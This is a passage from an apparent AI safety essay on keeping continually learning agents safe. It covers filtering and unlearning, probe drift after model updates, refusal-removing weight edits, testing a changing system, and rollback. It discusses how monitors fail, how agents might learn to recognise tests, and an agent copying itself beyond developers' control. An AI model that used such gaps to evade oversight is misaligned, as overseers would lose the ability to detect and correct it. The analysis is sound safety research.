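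A reward-first agent would have no such set of characters. A world-model-first agent might have one, because predicting people requires knowing how kind and cruel people act, but it would have no reason to act like any of them. Byrnes argues in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* that prediction alone teaches an agent what is, but not what ought to be. He points out that MuZero would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned 0.

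Synthetic documents could still teach either agent facts, including what its developers want, though true claims should last better than false ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to suppress models' knowledge of dangerous biology by having Claude rewrite research papers with errors and adding them to the last phase of pretraining. This did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised test scores, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models better at guessing the answers. An agent that kept learning could also discover that the documents were wrong. Experience would confirm a true statement about what its developers want, but the agent would still need some other reason to care about what they want.

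Refusal training strengthens a response the model already gives sometimes, and ordinary use can weaken it again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose users often object to refusals by saying they are security professionals. Many of them are, and they are happier when it helps. After thousands of such conversations, the assistant refuses less, although nobody has attacked it. Replay can prevent much of this weakening in a small language model, but a reward-first agent would have no refusals to preserve.

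### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering doesn't require human-like behaviour, because it limits a system's knowledge rather than its behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing the roughly 8 percent of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but had much less knowledge of dangerous biology. This knowledge was still hard to train into them after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers.

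One study compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on forbidden topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. Unlearning hides knowledge the model already has, so even training on harmless text can bring it back.

For an agent that never stops learning, 305 million tokens may not be much. If it learned from a billion tokens every five hours, and 0.1 percent of them concerned the forbidden topic, it would reach 305 million tokens on that topic in about 64 days. A reward-first agent might have no documents to filter, so developers would have to restrict where it explored. An AGI built to make discoveries could also rediscover the knowledge they had withheld.

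A system might not need to learn the information to use it. When O'Brien and colleagues put an abstract containing the answer in the prompt, models trained on filtered data answered well. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and access to the abstracts together. Freezing an agent would therefore stop it from learning forbidden knowledge, but it could still look that knowledge up.

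Developers could also filter the data the agent learns from after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that this would work better if the agent stored its lessons as text, because the filter could then check those lessons as well as what the agent had seen.

### How long probes stay accurate

Probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, can work without a pretrained language model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes for an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. The probes predict where the agent will move and which way it will push the boxes. The labels used to train them were easy to get, unlike labels for honesty, because the researchers could watch what the agent did next.

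Further training can make a probe inaccurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models and left the probes unchanged while the models were updated. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Compressing the models' weights hardly changed the AUC, but fine-tuning lowered it by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method, and made about one probe in seven unusable.

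The models usually still contained the information. New probes trained on the updated models recovered 98 percent of the lost accuracy in the median case. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of a model, fits a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and then uses the old probe h:

score = h(A·φ′(x))

Here φ′(x) stands for the new model's activations on prompt x. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it in the test.

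Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, got a more encouraging result without any repair. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to chatbots and reasoning models built from those models. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main test fell by no more than 0.011 and sometimes rose.

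The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on a set of prompts called XSTest, which Duan's most stable probes also used. The AUC of Duan's XSTest probes fell by 0.05 or more in only 8 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for probes that detected private information. How long a probe lasts may therefore depend a lot on what it detects.

Larger drifts could still build up over many updates. If each of ten updates turned a direction by 30 degrees, each time in an unrelated way, only (cos 30°)¹⁰, or about 24 percent, of the original signal would remain. A day's learning would probably change a model less than the updates Tsatsos studied, some of which used 800,000 training examples, but an agent could learn for hundreds of days.

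A probe can also make too many mistakes to serve as a reward, even if its accuracy doesn't drop when the model is updated. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A threshold that caught 90 percent of harmful requests on one test caught only 19 to 34 percent on another.

### Steering vectors and edited weights

Steering vectors can keep working as a model changes, though often less well. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to make a model better at mathematics kept between 28 and 74 percent of their benefit in several transfers between related models. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted still worked, although they were about 73 degrees away from the final ones. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly 90 degrees apart, so the early and final vectors were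 more similar than random ones would be.

Developers can also build steering into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this to make five chat models stop refusing harmful requests. The full version of the edit is

W′ = W − ddᵀW

where W is a matrix of weights and d is the direction in the activations linked to refusal. The edit removes whatever W would write along d. The average refusal rate fell from 90 to 6 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general instructions, of which only about 0.1 percent of the answers were refusals, and the rate rose to 61 percent.

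Yet across all the experiments, fine-tuning restored only 0.4 percent of what the edit had removed, so the models must have learned to refuse in another way. In a different setup, with reinforcement learning from a reward model, the steering lost only 2 percent of its effect. The difference seems to depend on how strongly the new training works against the edit, though the two setups also used different data.

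The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that developers could monitor the network after every update instead of relying on behavioural tests, whose results may no longer hold once the model has changed. They would check perhaps 50 features that implement refusal. But in the experiments by Glass and colleagues, monitoring only the edit would have shown almost no change while the behaviour came back. An edited critic could have the same problem if the agent learned to act without using the edited value. Developers would therefore still need behavioural tests alongside the monitoring.

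### Byrnes's doubts about interpretability

Byrnes supports research on interpreting neural networks but doubts that it can make a brain-like AGI safe by itself. Some parts of the AGI's world model might be impossible to understand, like the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. If each part takes careful study, nobody will get through millions of them. The AGI would also keep learning, so developers would have to keep pausing it to analyse it again, and a careless competitor who never paused would get ahead.

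With Duan's repair, developers repeating the analysis could find a concept again with much less work than it took the first time. But the repair assumes that the concept itself is unchanged and only the activations that represent it have changed. If the agent now has two ideas of honesty where it used to have one, developers can't use a map between old and new activations to work out which one they want.

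Developers could copy the agent and study the copy while the original kept working, so they might not have to pause it. But their findings would be out of date by however long the analysis took. For an agent that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, a day's delay would be like almost three years of human thought.

They also wouldn't need to understand millions of concepts to monitor a few important ones. Monitoring only those would leave gaps, since a dangerous plan could involve something the agent had only just thought of. The probe studies don't help with the salesperson's habits either, because somebody has to label examples before training a probe.

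Byrnes's worry about competition seems justified. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that the best reinforcement learning agents in use never stop adapting, because their circumstances keep changing. If that is right, frequent pauses would make an agent less useful, and its developer would have a reason to shorten them.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

A test before release measures the system as it was that day. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues say developers would ideally test a system after every step of learning, but this is infeasible when updates are frequent and each user's copy learns separately. They propose studying how systems change instead. Evaluators would put many copies through long sequences of simulated work, pausing the learning at intervals to test each copy. They would then use the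 results to train a monitor that predicts how new experiences will change a system's behaviour.

The monitor would work only if small differences between systems stayed small. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, they grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies doubled every day, a difference of 0.1 percent would reach 100 percent in ten days. Measuring the copies twice as precisely would extend the forecast by only one day.

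The simulations could also miss rare outcomes. Suppose one sequence of experiences in 10,000 leads an agent to settle into dangerous behaviour. A thousand simulated runs would have a 90 percent chance of missing it, but a million copies in use would produce about 100 dangerous agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both obstacles plausible but don't know how common they are. They recommend testing today's systems to find out, so that developers can choose learning methods that are easier to predict.

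Repeated testing can work well when researchers know the right answer. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes tests for AI systems that analyse data and keep improving. Researchers freeze each update and run it on simulated data that contain no real effect, so any effect it reports is a mistake. They also limit the chance of ever approving a bad version, not just the chance at each test. If 100 bad versions each had a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 99 percent. One way to keep the total risk below 5 percent is to allow 2.5 percent for the first version, 1.25 percent for the next, and so on.

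No comparable simulation exists for an agent's motives, because researchers don't know how an honest agent would act in every situation. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system behaves consistently, so testers don't need to know the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its last test. Similarly, developers could check whether an agent gives the same report when it expects an audit and when it doesn't, provided they can control what it expects. Chan notes that nobody has tried this on systems that keep learning and doubts that it would be enough.

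Frequent testing could also teach an agent to recognise tests. Developers could reduce this risk by testing a copy of the agent and then deleting the copy. However, if they keep only the versions that pass, they still select for passing for any reason, including recognising the test.

Updating a model in distinct steps makes testing easier. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper on medical AI, notes that this gives evaluators clear times to look for changes. Cursor already updates Composer this way. Developers could impose the same schedule on a brain-like AGI by stopping its learning between tests, but during those periods it couldn't build on anything it had just worked out.

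### Going back to a saved version

A saved copy of the weights stays the same whatever the agent learns later. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* counts the ability to undo an update among the features that would make learning agents safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers (not the unlearning method of the same name) that pause or undo learning when a system becomes hard to predict.

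If a language model keeps learning after it is tested, developers can roll it back to the version that passed. They could roll a world-model-first agent back to the point before it had any goals, then keep its knowledge and try a different goal without having to change an agent that already had one.

By the time a reward-first agent is competent, it already has goals, so developers have no competent version without goals to return to. They could return to an early version, but if they trained it with the same reward function, it would probably learn similar goals again. They would also have to change the reward function before retraining the agent from that version.

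Rollback also erases everything useful that the agent has learned since the save. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that developers don't know how to reliably remove only a harmful pattern from a model's weights. A company whose agent had spent months learning the business would therefore be reluctant to roll the agent back.

Restoring the weights also can't undo what the agent has already done. Even if developers ran a perfectly reliable test once a week, an agent that became dangerous at a random moment would run for three and a half days on average before they noticed. If it had copied itself to computers they didn't control during that time, rolling back their own copy wouldn't stop the others.
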